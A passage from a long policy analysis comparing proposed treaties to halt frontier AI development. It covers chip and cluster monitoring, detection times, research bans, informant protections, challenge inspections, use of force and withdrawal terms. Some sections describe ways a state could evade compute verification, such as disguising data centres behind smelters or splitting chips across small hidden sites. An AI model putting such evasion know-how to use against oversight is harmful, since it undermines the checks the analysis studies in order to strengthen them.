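The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles provides a partial precedent. For 13 years it let inspectors watch the gates of designated former missile plants, where they could weigh any vehicle big enough to carry a missile and sometimes X-ray it. Watching the gates of a chip factory would achieve less because chips are small enough to carry out in a pocket, so monitors would need records from inside. Monitors could recognise current AI chips by their unusually large amounts of fast memory and circuits specialised for multiplying matrices.

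Most of the relevant factories belong to TSMC in Taiwan, whose status China disputes. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty but accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States, and the drafters propose something similar for chips. China's emerging chip industry would also need its own monitors.

Members could normally sell AI chips to each other. Selling chipmaking machines would need the unanimous consent of the Executive Council, because a factory can supply a country with new chips long after it has left the agreement, whereas the chips it already has are useful for only a few years. The council could also cap annual chip production to stop members from stockpiling chips before leaving.

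These controls would affect states outside the agreement most. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips, and would need the CTB's permission to sell them any other chip made with a process of 28 nanometres or finer, including smartphone processors. Outsiders could still rent computing power in member countries, under the same monitoring as everyone else, although the drafters mention the possibility of cutting off this access too. A government might therefore join mainly to protect its supply of ordinary electronics.

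The draft is less clear about small buyers. Article V lets a laboratory keep a few unmonitored chips, but Article VI requires monitors to track all new AI chips until they are in declared clusters. Read literally, these articles would let the laboratory keep its old chips but not replace them. Article VI would also apply to gaming cards if the annex classified them as AI chips, which is almost certainly unintended.

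### How investigators would find existing clusters

Appendix D of the draft estimates how quickly governments could find clusters of different sizes and rates 11 methods of finding them. Its times assume the same 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation as before. The last two columns show how useful the methods would be to foreign verifiers.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by | Satellites and power data | Inspections |
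|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 | Satellites somewhat useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 | Not useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 | Not useful | Somewhat useful |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never | Not useful | Not useful |

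Size matters so much because large data centres use enough electricity to be noticed. One H100 draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home. A hundred thousand need 70 megawatts before any cooling, which requires transmission lines visible in commercial satellite images. An owner could bury the lines, but the digging would be slow and also visible. The owner might instead hide the data centre behind an industry that uses similar amounts of power, such as aluminium smelting, so inspectors might have to visit every smelter. Sixteen H100s draw only 11 kilowatts, which no power company would notice.

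To find undeclared clusters of fewer than about 1,000 chips, investigators would compare declared clusters with several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. They would also interview the technicians who install cooling systems, and police could pose as buyers or sellers of smuggled chips. Governments could bundle location tracking with essential security updates, but this would mostly catch individuals, since a state could do without the updates or defeat the tracking.

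The ratings depend on who is searching. Interviews and other human intelligence are very useful to a government looking for clusters of 100 chips or more in its own country, but only somewhat useful to foreign verifiers. The ratings for whistleblowers are reversed, presumably because foreign verifiers have few other ways to see inside the country. Sting operations are useful only at home, since running one in another country would violate its sovereignty.

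For the smallest clusters, the appendix gives foreign verifiers four methods: mandatory reports, sales records, monitoring of the black market, and whistleblowers. A government that wanted to hide a cluster would control the reports and could falsify much of the sales records. The other two methods depend on an informant or a lucky find. All four are well suited to catching a careless company but much less suited to catching a state, the case that worries the United States and China most.

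A few large sites hold most of the world's AI chips, so investigators could register the majority of chips very quickly, even if they needed two years to register the majority of clusters. This estimate comes from a statistical model of known AI supercomputers and would be too optimistic if owners had hidden many large clusters.

The timetable also assumes that, before the agreement took effect, governments would already be tracking clusters above 1,000 chips, training inspectors and installing cameras. On the first day, their staff would arrive at the major data centres to stop anyone from removing chips. The appendix barely covers owners who resist in court or officials who stall. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles out of their analysis, so such delays would add to the technical difficulties they describe.

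### 120 days or two years

Article V of the treaty gives governments 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster, but the appendix estimates that they would need two years to find those with 16 to 100 chips. By that estimate, most large countries would miss the deadline and be in breach of the treaty.

Under the appendix, owners should have reported all covered clusters by day 100. On a sympathetic reading, the remaining time is for tracking down owners who have not reported. But Article V requires each government to "locate" all the clusters, which it cannot do just by publishing a form and waiting. The physical work might also overrun. Scher and colleagues mention that some countries may first have to build more data centre space for the chips they collect.

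An undetected cluster of just under 100 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months, so its owner could finish about six forbidden runs in the two years before the target date. Each run would be smaller than DeepSeek-V3's, and the drafters would not expect the resulting models to be dangerous if they were trained with 2025 methods. Many small clusters controlled by one government would be more worrying. If a state hid 10,000 chips across about 100 such sites and managed to link them efficiently, it would have enough computing power to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day.

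The unrealistic deadline could also damage trust. If inspectors found an unregistered cluster in the second year, the other side would have to decide whether it was an oversight or part of a secret programme. If every register were incomplete, a gap would no longer be evidence of bad faith, but a hostile government could still treat one as a violation when that suited it.

The draft's commentary suggests a partial remedy, in which governments might declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those above 10,000 in the following 30, with later dates for smaller ones. Negotiators could extend this schedule by giving governments two years to declare clusters below 100 chips, while keeping the early deadline for owners to report them. The commentary warns that a staged schedule would give states more time to hide chips. But it also notes that the 1963 test ban treaty left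 out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect, and a duty that governments can meet may be more useful than one they will all miss.

### Watching the chips at work

Once the chips were in declared buildings, monitors would have to find out how the chips were being used. Occasional visits to a large site could miss a forbidden training run, since 10,000 H100s can complete one within a day. Article VII therefore provides for continuous monitoring and lets the CTB combine several methods.

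Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would show whether anyone had moved chips or rerouted cables. Instruments would measure power use and network traffic, and the CTB would rerun some of the work the operator had declared. Each method covers a weakness in another. For example, a rerun can confirm a declared task but would miss an undeclared one on the next rack. A power meter would show that those chips were busy, though not what they were running. Built-in controls could be added as they matured, including a way for the Executive Council to switch chips off remotely.

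The CTB could also make training physically difficult. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so a data centre with slow cables could run an existing model but not train a new one. This would allow lighter inspection, but it depends on training methods staying as they are, and researchers have already reduced the communication that training requires. The draft would restrict research on distributed training to help keep slow cables effective. The CTB could also limit the chips' speed, or the number formats they may use, to separate AI from other computing.

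If the CTB decided it could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to turn them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. A company could therefore do everything asked of it and still lose the use of its chips because no one had invented a good enough way to monitor them.

Some private businesses already have permanent government inspectors. The US nuclear regulator keeps two at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate unless a government inspector is present. The IAEA runs more than 1,400 cameras and 400 sensors around the world. But a slaughterhouse inspector works for the owner's own government and would learn little that a foreign competitor wanted to know.

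Some critics would go further and destroy the chips. A state that wanted to break the treaty would then have to rebuild its chip industry first, which might take a decade or more and would be hard to hide. If the chips still exist, it might only need to expel the inspectors and start training. The drafters accept this shorter warning time because they believe monitoring can work, and because destroying the chips would also end the useful services that run on them.

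### Lighter treatment for military sites

Armies and intelligence agencies own computers that exceed the 16-H100 threshold but may not be used for AI, and they would not want foreigners inside their facilities. Article VII therefore allows monitoring methods to vary by site, depending on how likely the chips are to be used for AI and how sensitive the site is for national security. Foreign inspectors might get less physical access to a military data centre, and would follow stricter security rules when they did enter. Automated instruments would do more of the monitoring there.

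Neither the United States nor China would be likely to sign without a concession of this kind. Scher and colleagues insist that inspectors would still have to verify that sensitive sites were not being used for forbidden work. Other members might consider the arrangement unfair, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, because a university with 20 chips could face closer inspection than an army with thousands.

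The concession also puts the weakest checks where a state would most likely put a secret project. Automated monitoring is less mature than human inspection, and a military owner has more skill and motive to defeat it than a company does. The rule that unverifiable chips must be switched off would still apply in principle. But each member of the Executive Council can veto the CTB's decisions, so the United States or China could block an order to shut down its own military data centre. The other country would then have to rely on its spies and satellites, or treat the refusal as a sign of breakout.

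## The MIRI draft: researchers, informants and inspections of suspected sites

Even if governments found every large chip cluster, their control over AI would weaken as researchers learned to train models with less computation. Article VIII of the MIRI draft therefore restricts some research, and Article IX provides ways to monitor researchers. Article X covers intelligence, informants and inspections of suspected sites. Articles XI, XII and XV set out what may happen when a state violates the treaty or withdraws from it.

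### Why limits on chips would not last

Scher and colleagues take the threefold yearly fall in computation from a 2024 study of past progress by Ho and colleagues. At that rate, a training run that needs 16 H100s today would need about five after one year, two after two years and fewer than one after three. Based on MIRI's estimate of consumer hardware, a single home computer could do the work within four to five years, if it had enough memory.

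The threefold rate is an average and may not hold at every scale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites later work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several important innovations depends on the size of the training run. A method that saves a large developer a lot of computation might save the owner of 16 chips much less, so the rate is only a rough guide to how quickly small clusters would become dangerous.

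Steady progress would give governments time to lower their limits, but a sudden advance like the transformer, which alone would have cut the 16 chips to about two, might not. Scher and colleagues also worry that some approaches other than deep learning, the method behind today's models, might need far less computing power. They expect large savings to be possible, since current models need much more data to learn than people do.

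### Banned and controlled research

Article VIII would restrict four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or greatly reduce the computation it needs
- methods for training ASI across scattered, unmonitored sites, or for evading the compute thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Chip design is on the list partly because a data centre with more efficient chips would use less electricity and be easier to hide. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and medical diagnosis, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

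A Research Controls division within the CTB would classify restricted research as "controlled" or "banned". Governments would monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They would have to prevent banned research, and nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. These rules would also apply to work split between countries, for example when a company in one country employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

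The draft leaves the division to decide which topics belong in each class, and the division could move the boundary as the field changed. In an emergency, the CTB's director could immediately change the definition of restricted research for up to 30 days. Researchers could ask the division to clarify or move a boundary, but could not appeal to an independent body.

Researchers could make a restricted discovery by accident. For example, a team training a model to predict protein shapes might find a way to learn from less data that worked equally well for chatbots. Article IX would require governments to set up a secure channel for reporting such discoveries and keeping them from spreading. The researchers could be unable to publish what they found, even if they had broken no rule when they began.

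### Whom governments would monitor

Each government would have a domestic agency stay in contact with researchers in fields close to the restricted research, explain the rules to them and punish violations. Scher and colleagues think the penalties might need to be severe. They suggest that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build ASI as a crime against humanity.

Governments would also want evidence that other countries were enforcing the ban. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or who work in related fields, with officials from the researcher's own government present to prevent misconduct. The Research Controls division could track where these people worked. The United States and China could place auditors inside high-risk organisations, including former AI laboratories.

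Some of these measures have milder precedents. IAEA inspectors may interview a plant's operators when looking for undeclared nuclear material. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. A similar programme could help AI researchers who lose their jobs because of the treaty.

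How intrusive the monitoring would be depends on how many people it covered. Scher and colleagues give estimates for five overlapping groups.

| Group | Estimated size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds | One laboratory head would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models add up to 2,708, and several companies publish no list |
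| Attendees of leading AI conferences | About 70,000 | Estimated attendance |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Ten companies employ 896,000 people, most of them outside the core technical staff |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Users of a model-sharing site and students of a popular online course |

Interviewing the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills would be practical. At two interviews each working day, one official could interview about 440 people a year. A dozen officials could therefore interview the 5,000 company staff every year, and about 160 could interview everyone who attends the conferences.

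It would be harder to know whether the list contained the right people. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might develop an alternative approach to AI. These researchers might never have worked for a leading company, and employment records would not show what people did outside their jobs. To be confident of catching a small group, governments would have to monitor far more people, most of whom had no connection to forbidden work.

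### Methods for checking a research ban

In his 2025 talk, Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points and described his list of methods as a "kitchen sink approach". His 2026 paper examines the problem in more detail and lists 28 measures, a few of which are meant to prevent violations rather than detect them. He considers three kinds of violator: a state with a secret project, an established company, and academics or others with few resources.

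Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be most effective against secret projects. Investigators could also search homes, offices and computers, because researchers usually keep notes and records of their experiments. An international judge appointed with the host country's consent might approve each search, to prevent both lax policing and foreign overreach. Other listed methods include sting operations and polygraphs, although scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

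An established company would be easier to monitor because inspectors would know where to look. An AI system could read the company's code and experiment logs and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets better than human review would. Inspectors would have to make sure the company submitted everything and nobody had tricked or tampered with the AI. They could also oversee monitoring software on employees' work devices, review employees' research plans and papers in advance, and require them to work in secure rooms without their phones.

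On registered chips, inspectors could check training code for new methods, as the MIRI draft already proposes. They could also use software to scan all user prompts and model responses for signs of restricted research. AI companies already scan for some prohibited uses, but it would be difficult to prove to outsiders that the scanning was complete. Scanning would also extend monitoring from AI researchers to the general public, even if the software passed only suspicious cases to a human.

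These methods would all miss research on unregistered chips. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, one of his co-authors on the MIRI draft, of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced around half of the innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100s. Eight H100s is half of what the MIRI draft would let anyone own without monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small.

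Methods that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers working in secret would eventually need more chips to test their results. If they tried to use a registered data centre, inspectors could recognise the new method in their code. This check would be useful against academics and companies, but not against a state with its own hidden data centre. Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem for a research ban.

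He also expects the law itself to have a large effect, because most researchers and investors would avoid a field that could send them to prison. He informally estimates that effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1% to 10% of its earlier level. For 5,000 company researchers, that would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500. They would have much less money and computing power, but MIRI believes that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development today.

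Automating AI research could make this approach obsolete. Interviews and whistleblowers work because research needs people, who may talk. Once AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share, perhaps all, of AI research by the time an agreement takes effect, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this shift is well under way. He sees only one advantage, which is that strict monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

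### Objections on scientific freedom

A ban on publishing and teaching ideas would conflict with scientific freedom, and in the United States perhaps with the First Amendment. The closest American precedent is the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons, under which information is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thought of it. The government tried to enforce the rule in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule was constitutional.

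Scher also discusses *Bernstein v. United States*, a challenge to export controls on cryptography. People often cite the case to show that computer code can be protected speech, but it ended without a binding precedent. American courts could therefore either strike down or uphold a ban on AI research.

He replies that banning AI research is "only a little crazy", because governments already restrict other research. Export controls forbid some scientists to share their results with certain foreigners, and secrecy orders can prevent inventors from publishing or even using their own inventions. Biologists also restrained themselves at the 1975 Asilomar conference, where they agreed on voluntary guidelines that prohibited some especially dangerous genetic experiments. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin by restricting funding and publication, since most researchers want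 to obey the law and keep their jobs.

The precedents show that governments can restrict research, but most covered a narrower field than AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of AI is already widespread in the private sector, which makes a broad ban harder. Cryptography is also a discouraging precedent, because the United States treated cryptographic methods as munitions until 1996 but then gave up those controls. Encryption is now part of everyday software.

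Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Their main defence, which does not depend on precedent, is that restricting a specialised field would be less harmful than monitoring home computers or abandoning the halt. They hope the effects outside AI would be negligible, but accept that the ban might have to be broad within AI.

Some researchers who share MIRI's fears object that a ban could slow the safety research needed to end the halt. They want to experiment on more capable models and use them as assistants, under strict control. A safety team could apply to the CTB for an exemption, but it would have to persuade officials whose main task is to keep AI from becoming more capable.

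Scher warns that without good safeguards, some of his 28 measures could be used for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more likely to lead to authoritarian rule, because one to ten people might end up controlling an obedient superintelligence. They would limit abuse through narrow legal powers, shared international control and transparency. Their argument will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who doubt it is coming would see the monitoring as a definite loss of freedom in return for protection from a speculative danger.

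### Intelligence and informants

Under Article X, the CTB would collect information from its members' intelligence agencies instead of running its own. Scher and colleagues expect those agencies to watch for superintelligence projects anyway. As in the Cold War missile treaties, members would promise not to interfere with one another's national technical means or deliberately hide activities from them. The agreement would also encourage, but not require, members to look for dangerous projects in countries outside it.

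The United States and China would each run an independent verification effort, and the CTB would have to give both countries everything it received, unfiltered. This would assure them that the CTB was not hiding evidence, but it could discourage others from sharing evidence with the CTB. If Japan sent the CTB evidence of a secret Chinese data centre, the CTB would have to pass it to China, which might then work out how Japan had obtained it. Intelligence agencies normally share secrets on condition that the recipient does not pass them on. Scher and colleagues mention this practice as a model for protecting information, but it is hard to reconcile with unfiltered sharing.

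Informants could face the same problem. Article X requires the CTB to protect their identities and reveal them only when strictly necessary, but it also requires the CTB to give the United States and China all the information it receives. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret Chinese project would need to know which rule took priority. The draft also protects people who report to a member state, so the engineer might be safer approaching the American government directly. A final text could solve the problem by exempting informants' identities from the sharing rule.

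The protections are otherwise broad, covering employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who report violations in good faith, as well as relatives and associates who help them or are at risk because of them. Confidentiality agreements could not prevent a report, and a government that punished an informant would itself violate the agreement. Members would offer informants and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear treaties lack such protection, so a nuclear informant has to rely on the laws of the country they are accusing.

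Asylum for people with dangerous knowledge has precedents. A 1949 US law allowed up to 100 defectors a year to enter with their immediate families, and a 1992 law provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union. Money could also encourage people to inform. Scher cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI draft includes no payments, because governments might see them as bribes for informants to betray their countries.

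Informants are especially valuable for detecting military projects, which foreign intelligence agencies may be unable to penetrate. But a promise of asylum helps only someone who can leave the country, and a state could confine the staff of a secret laboratory and watch their families.

### Inspecting a suspected site

If intelligence or an informant pointed to a hidden site, any member could request a challenge inspection. The Executive Council could ask for more information, take no further action or approve the request. After approval, the inspected state would have 24 hours to grant access. In the meantime, officials from another member could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. At most 20 such inspections could take place in one member's territory each year.

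Within a day, a site's operators could erase files or send them elsewhere over a network, but they could not empty a large data centre unnoticed, especially with officials at the gates. Challenge inspections would therefore be much better at finding hidden chips than at proving what kind of research people had done with them.

Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure for inspecting suspected sites on the Chemical Weapons Convention but changed its most important rule. The MIRI draft requires every council member to consent to an inspection, whereas Article IX of the Convention lets an inspection go ahead unless a large majority of its council votes to stop it.

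| | MIRI draft | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Every council member must agree. | The inspection proceeds unless three-quarters of all council members vote against it within 12 hours. |
| Grounds for refusal | None specified | The request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. |
| Vote of the inspected state | It votes if it is on the council. | It may not vote, and neither may the state that made the request. |
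| Notice | Access within 24 hours of the council's decision | At least 12 hours before inspectors reach the country's point of entry |
| Choice of inspectors | Both the inspected and the requesting state must approve them. | The head of the inspectorate chooses them. |

The chemical council has 41 members, according to Space War's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020), so a suspected state would need 31 votes to stop an inspection. It may still protect sensitive installations and secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Under the MIRI draft, the initial council consists of the United States and China, and either country could block an inspection of itself or an ally with a single vote.

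The Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rule would not work on a council of two, because if neither the accuser nor the accused could vote, nobody could decide on an American request to inspect a Chinese site. Excluding only the accused would let each country inspect the other on demand. That might be acceptable, since the draft's limit of 20 inspections a year would prevent either side from using them for harassment. A larger council could adopt the convention's rule more easily. Scher cites the convention's lack of a right of refusal as a model for searches, which suggests that he sees value in a stronger rule than the one he helped to draft.

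Defenders of the veto can argue that neither country would sign without it. They can also argue that using it would look like an admission of guilt, but a government might refuse an inspection because the site contained unrelated military secrets. The other side could not tell whether the government was protecting those secrets or hiding a violation, and settling such doubts is the main purpose of an inspection.

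A stronger rule would not guarantee that states used it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, reported in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. In June 2026, Scher described the right to request one as still unused.

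States have preferred less confrontational methods. OPCW teams have worked in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere under other arrangements. Members can also ask the council to obtain an explanation from a state they suspect, and that state must provide it within ten days. France and other members jointly made such a request in March 2026, as the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records.

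States also did not request a challenge inspection after the chemical attack in Douma, Syria, in April 2018. The United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites a week later. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested one instead. The case suggests that a government confident in its own intelligence may not wait for inspectors, even when it has a strong legal right to send them.

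Practical obstacles could also delay an inspection. The OPCW found that, by the end of May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not designated the points of entry that inspectors would use, 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies, and 20 had not given adequate information about visas for inspectors. An AI inspectorate with a 24-hour deadline would have to settle these details with every member in advance.

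### From a violation to military force

Under Article XI, a state that suspected another of a violation would first ask it for an explanation. The suspected state would have to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the accuser could take the matter to the Executive Council. If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, order the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions" under Article XII.

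Even five days might be too long, because by MIRI's figures 10,000 H100s could complete a prohibited training run in 28 hours. The council also decides by consensus, so a finding against the United States or China would need that country's agreement.

Article XII would let any member bypass that veto if it had credible evidence that someone was building ASI or was about to. The member could take protective actions against another member, an outside state or a private group without the council's prior approval. These actions include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, the member would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

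Under the draft, any use of force must be necessary and proportionate, and the acting state must try to minimise harm to civilians. The state must publish a statement that identifies its targets and explains what would make it stop. It may not use force to seize territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action, and the council reviews each action afterwards. The consensus rule would apply to that review too, so the United States or China could block a ruling against its own attack.

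Under these rules, the United States could bomb a suspected Chinese data centre without China's consent but would need that consent to inspect it. A right to inspect on demand would reduce the risk of an attack based on faulty intelligence. The promise not to retaliate would do little to reassure a government planning to strike a nuclear-armed state.

Scher and colleagues reply that states will take such action with or without a treaty if they feel sufficiently threatened. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In their view, an explicit rule deters violations better and lets the treaty limit how states use force. They insist that military action must be a last resort. But an explicit rule could make an attack easier to justify, particularly since the attacking state would judge for itself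 whether its evidence was credible.

### Leaving the agreement

Under Article XV, the agreement has no end date. A member could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, which is standard wording in arms-control treaties. It would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

During those 12 months, the departing state would have to export all its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to places the Executive Council approved, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it would remain subject to protective actions. Scher and colleagues found no clear precedent for such conditions. For the United States, withdrawal would mean giving up most of its AI industry, which would defeat most governments' purpose in leaving.

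The conditions are meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, after which it tested a bomb despite the threat of sanctions. But they would work only if the departing state cooperated or the others could force it to. Scher and colleagues therefore mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's data centres, require joint approval for chips to keep running, or move important hardware to third countries that could seize it. Either government could then stop the other's AI work without an attack, but both would be vulnerable to this from the day they signed.

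## What each text would demand of a data centre, a university and a researcher

A company with a data centre of 100,000 H100-equivalents, a university department with 64 H100s and a machine-learning researcher who has left a frontier AI company would each rank the texts differently by how much each would demand of them. For *A Narrow Path*, the comparison uses the licences in ControlAI's American brief, which give the most detail.

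### The company's data centre

At full speed, 100,000 H100s perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours and 10²⁵ in 28 hours. Every plan would therefore cover the company, but the plans differ on who would inspect it and what work it could continue.

The MIRI draft would bring the most change on the first day. Staff from the company's government and from the international verification effort would arrive to stop anyone removing chips, while aircraft watched for suspicious activity. The company could stay in its building, but the draft calls for governments to avoid keeping AI chips alongside ordinary computers, so it might have to separate the two. Scher and colleagues concede that separating them may not be worth the trouble.

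Under the conditional treaty, the company could keep training large models, so its auditors would have more to inspect. They could examine the weights and internal signals of its newest model, which would not exist under the MIRI draft. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation that only public auditors with security clearance should do this work, so the company would mostly be revealing its secrets to its own government.

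The MIRI draft would share information about smaller, permitted models much more widely. The Coalition Technical Body (CTB) could ask for a copy of each one. Under Article XIII, member states would not get access to a model they did not train unless its owner agrees. Article X, however, requires the CTB to give the United States and China all the information it receives, which could include copies of models. A final text would have to settle which article takes priority. The CTB's director could also publish detailed test results if this might be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction.

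ControlAI's regulator would learn about the company mainly from paperwork on its hardware, customers and plans for reducing risk. In an emergency, *A Narrow Path* would call on the computing provider or the developer to shut a model down. One reader objected that a company might hesitate because it would lose money, and suggested letting the regulator shut the model down itself. Companies could then sue for damages if the shutdown was needless.

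Aguirre's plan, *Keep the Future Human*, would leave the company more freedom than any other text except the conditional treaty. Its initial speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second is just above the whole site's capacity, so the company could devote every chip to a single model. As a first step, the company would have to register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP in an American government database. No inspector would need to visit, but an authority could turn off the entire site by withholding the chips' licences.

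### The university

The university's 64 H100s would have cost about $2 million in 2025. At full speed they perform 10²¹ FLOP in 4.4 hours, 10²² in 44 hours, 10²³ in 18 days, 10²⁴ in six months and 10²⁵ in five years. Depending on its threshold, a plan could therefore affect computing jobs that take an afternoon, or only jobs so large that the department is unlikely ever to run them.

The department has four times as many chips as the MIRI draft would let anyone keep unmonitored. It would have to declare them and would probably lose its machine room, because the draft requires clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips to be moved to secured sites on a set timetable. Researchers could still use the chips remotely. A doctoral student adapting an existing model would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors for a job that took more than 44 hours at full speed. A job that took more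 than 18 days would be illegal without an exemption. The department could not escape these rules by giving up 48 chips, because the draft forbids breaking up a cluster to bring it below the limit. Hiding chips would also be difficult, because governments can easily obtain records of academic purchases.

The 2023 treaty by Miotti and Wasil would be harsher than the MIRI draft on a department that uses models without training them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, whose weights anyone can download, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The treaty would ban the university from possessing it, whereas the MIRI draft would let the university keep running it. The treaty would also require the department to show safeguards for any model it trained for more than an afternoon.

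ControlAI's licensing rules would mostly not apply to the department, because its computing speed is about two-thirds of the level at which a data centre needs a licence. The department would need an application licence if it built a product on a licensed model, but approval would be automatic if the product was substantially similar to one already licensed. The bans on dangerous capabilities would still apply, because they cover models of every size.

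The conditional treaty's effect on the university would depend on a threshold that the AI safety institutes have yet to set. At 10²¹ FLOP, the department would need a public audit for a training run that takes an afternoon, while at 10²⁵ FLOP it would only have to report its chip purchases.

The two hardware plans would also treat the department differently. Aguirre's reporting duty begins at about 16 times the department's computing speed, whereas the Compute Pause Button would register every high-performance chip, so all 64 would be in its database. Neither plan would fully control chips the university already owns. According to *Keep the Future Human*, software and firmware updates should provide many of the controls, but robust versions would need new chips.

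### The researcher who has left

Only the MIRI draft has provisions for people who no longer work on frontier AI. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, and the CTB could monitor where they worked. The provisions apply to anyone who has "previously worked" on restricted topics, with no time limit, so a person who left a laboratory ten years ago to teach school physics could still be covered. The draft does not specify whether a researcher may refuse an interview. It calls for the CTB to keep as much sensitive information as possible out of its reports to the Executive Council.

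The researcher also could not teach or publish banned methods, including any learned in their old job. They would have strong protection if they reported a violation, since a confidentiality agreement with their former employer could not stop them. Searches of homes and computers appear only in Scher's later list of possible measures, not in the draft treaty.

The 2023 treaty requires governments to report to the UN Security Council any individual or group suspected of developing highly dangerous AI. A researcher working alone could therefore come to the council's attention before the treaty had any international inspectors. A researcher who was still developing AI would also have to share evidence of other people's suspected violations.

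Monitoring under the remaining plans would pick up the researcher mainly as a cloud customer. The conditional treaty would require cloud companies to check who their customers are. Scholefield and colleagues describe a version in which the provider reports a company's personnel and intended uses, and flags customers who match a high-risk profile. A researcher who founded a start-up and rented computing power could appear in such a report. ControlAI's regulator could also set standards against insider threats, and an employer might meet them by vetting or watching its staff, which would affect the researcher only until they left.

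### The three cases side by side

In the table, "exempt" means the text sets a limit and the case falls below it. "No provision" means the text does not address the matter. "Licence brief" refers to ControlAI's American brief.

| Text | What someone must declare | Who may enter or ask questions | What they may see | What they may order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data centre, 100,000 H100-equivalents** | | | | |
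| 2023 treaty | Number and location of chips | Left to negotiation | Left to negotiation | National ban on models above 10²⁴ FLOP; no provision for agency orders |
| Licence brief | Hardware, customers, plans for reducing risk | No provision | Licence applications and records | Shutdown of models and products |
| Conditional treaty | Chip purchases, customers' computing use | Public and private auditors, inspectors | Model weights, security, staff attitudes to safety | Pause in developing a model |
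| Aguirre's plan | Large training runs and fast models | No provision for the caps | Automatic readings, proof of training | Chips off |
| Pause Button | Every chip, large customers | Auditors, surprise inspectors | Computing logs, security and access records | Chips off, runs stopped at the cap |
| MIRI draft | Every chip and its work | Inspectors with continuous access | Chip use; code and data for permitted training | Chips off, runs refused or paused, sites merged |
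| **University, 64 H100s** | | | | |
| 2023 treaty | Safeguards for models above 10²¹ FLOP; chips only if 64 is a "large" number | Left to negotiation | Left to negotiation | National ban on models above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Licence brief | Exempt, except for products built on licensed models | No provision | Product applications | Shutdown of a dangerous model |
| Conditional treaty | Chip purchases | Depends on threshold | Depends on threshold | Depends on threshold |
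| Aguirre's plan | Exempt | Exempt | Automatic readings, if chips have the controls | Chips off, if they have the controls |
| Pause Button | Every chip | No provision for small sites | Database entries | Chips off, if they have the controls |
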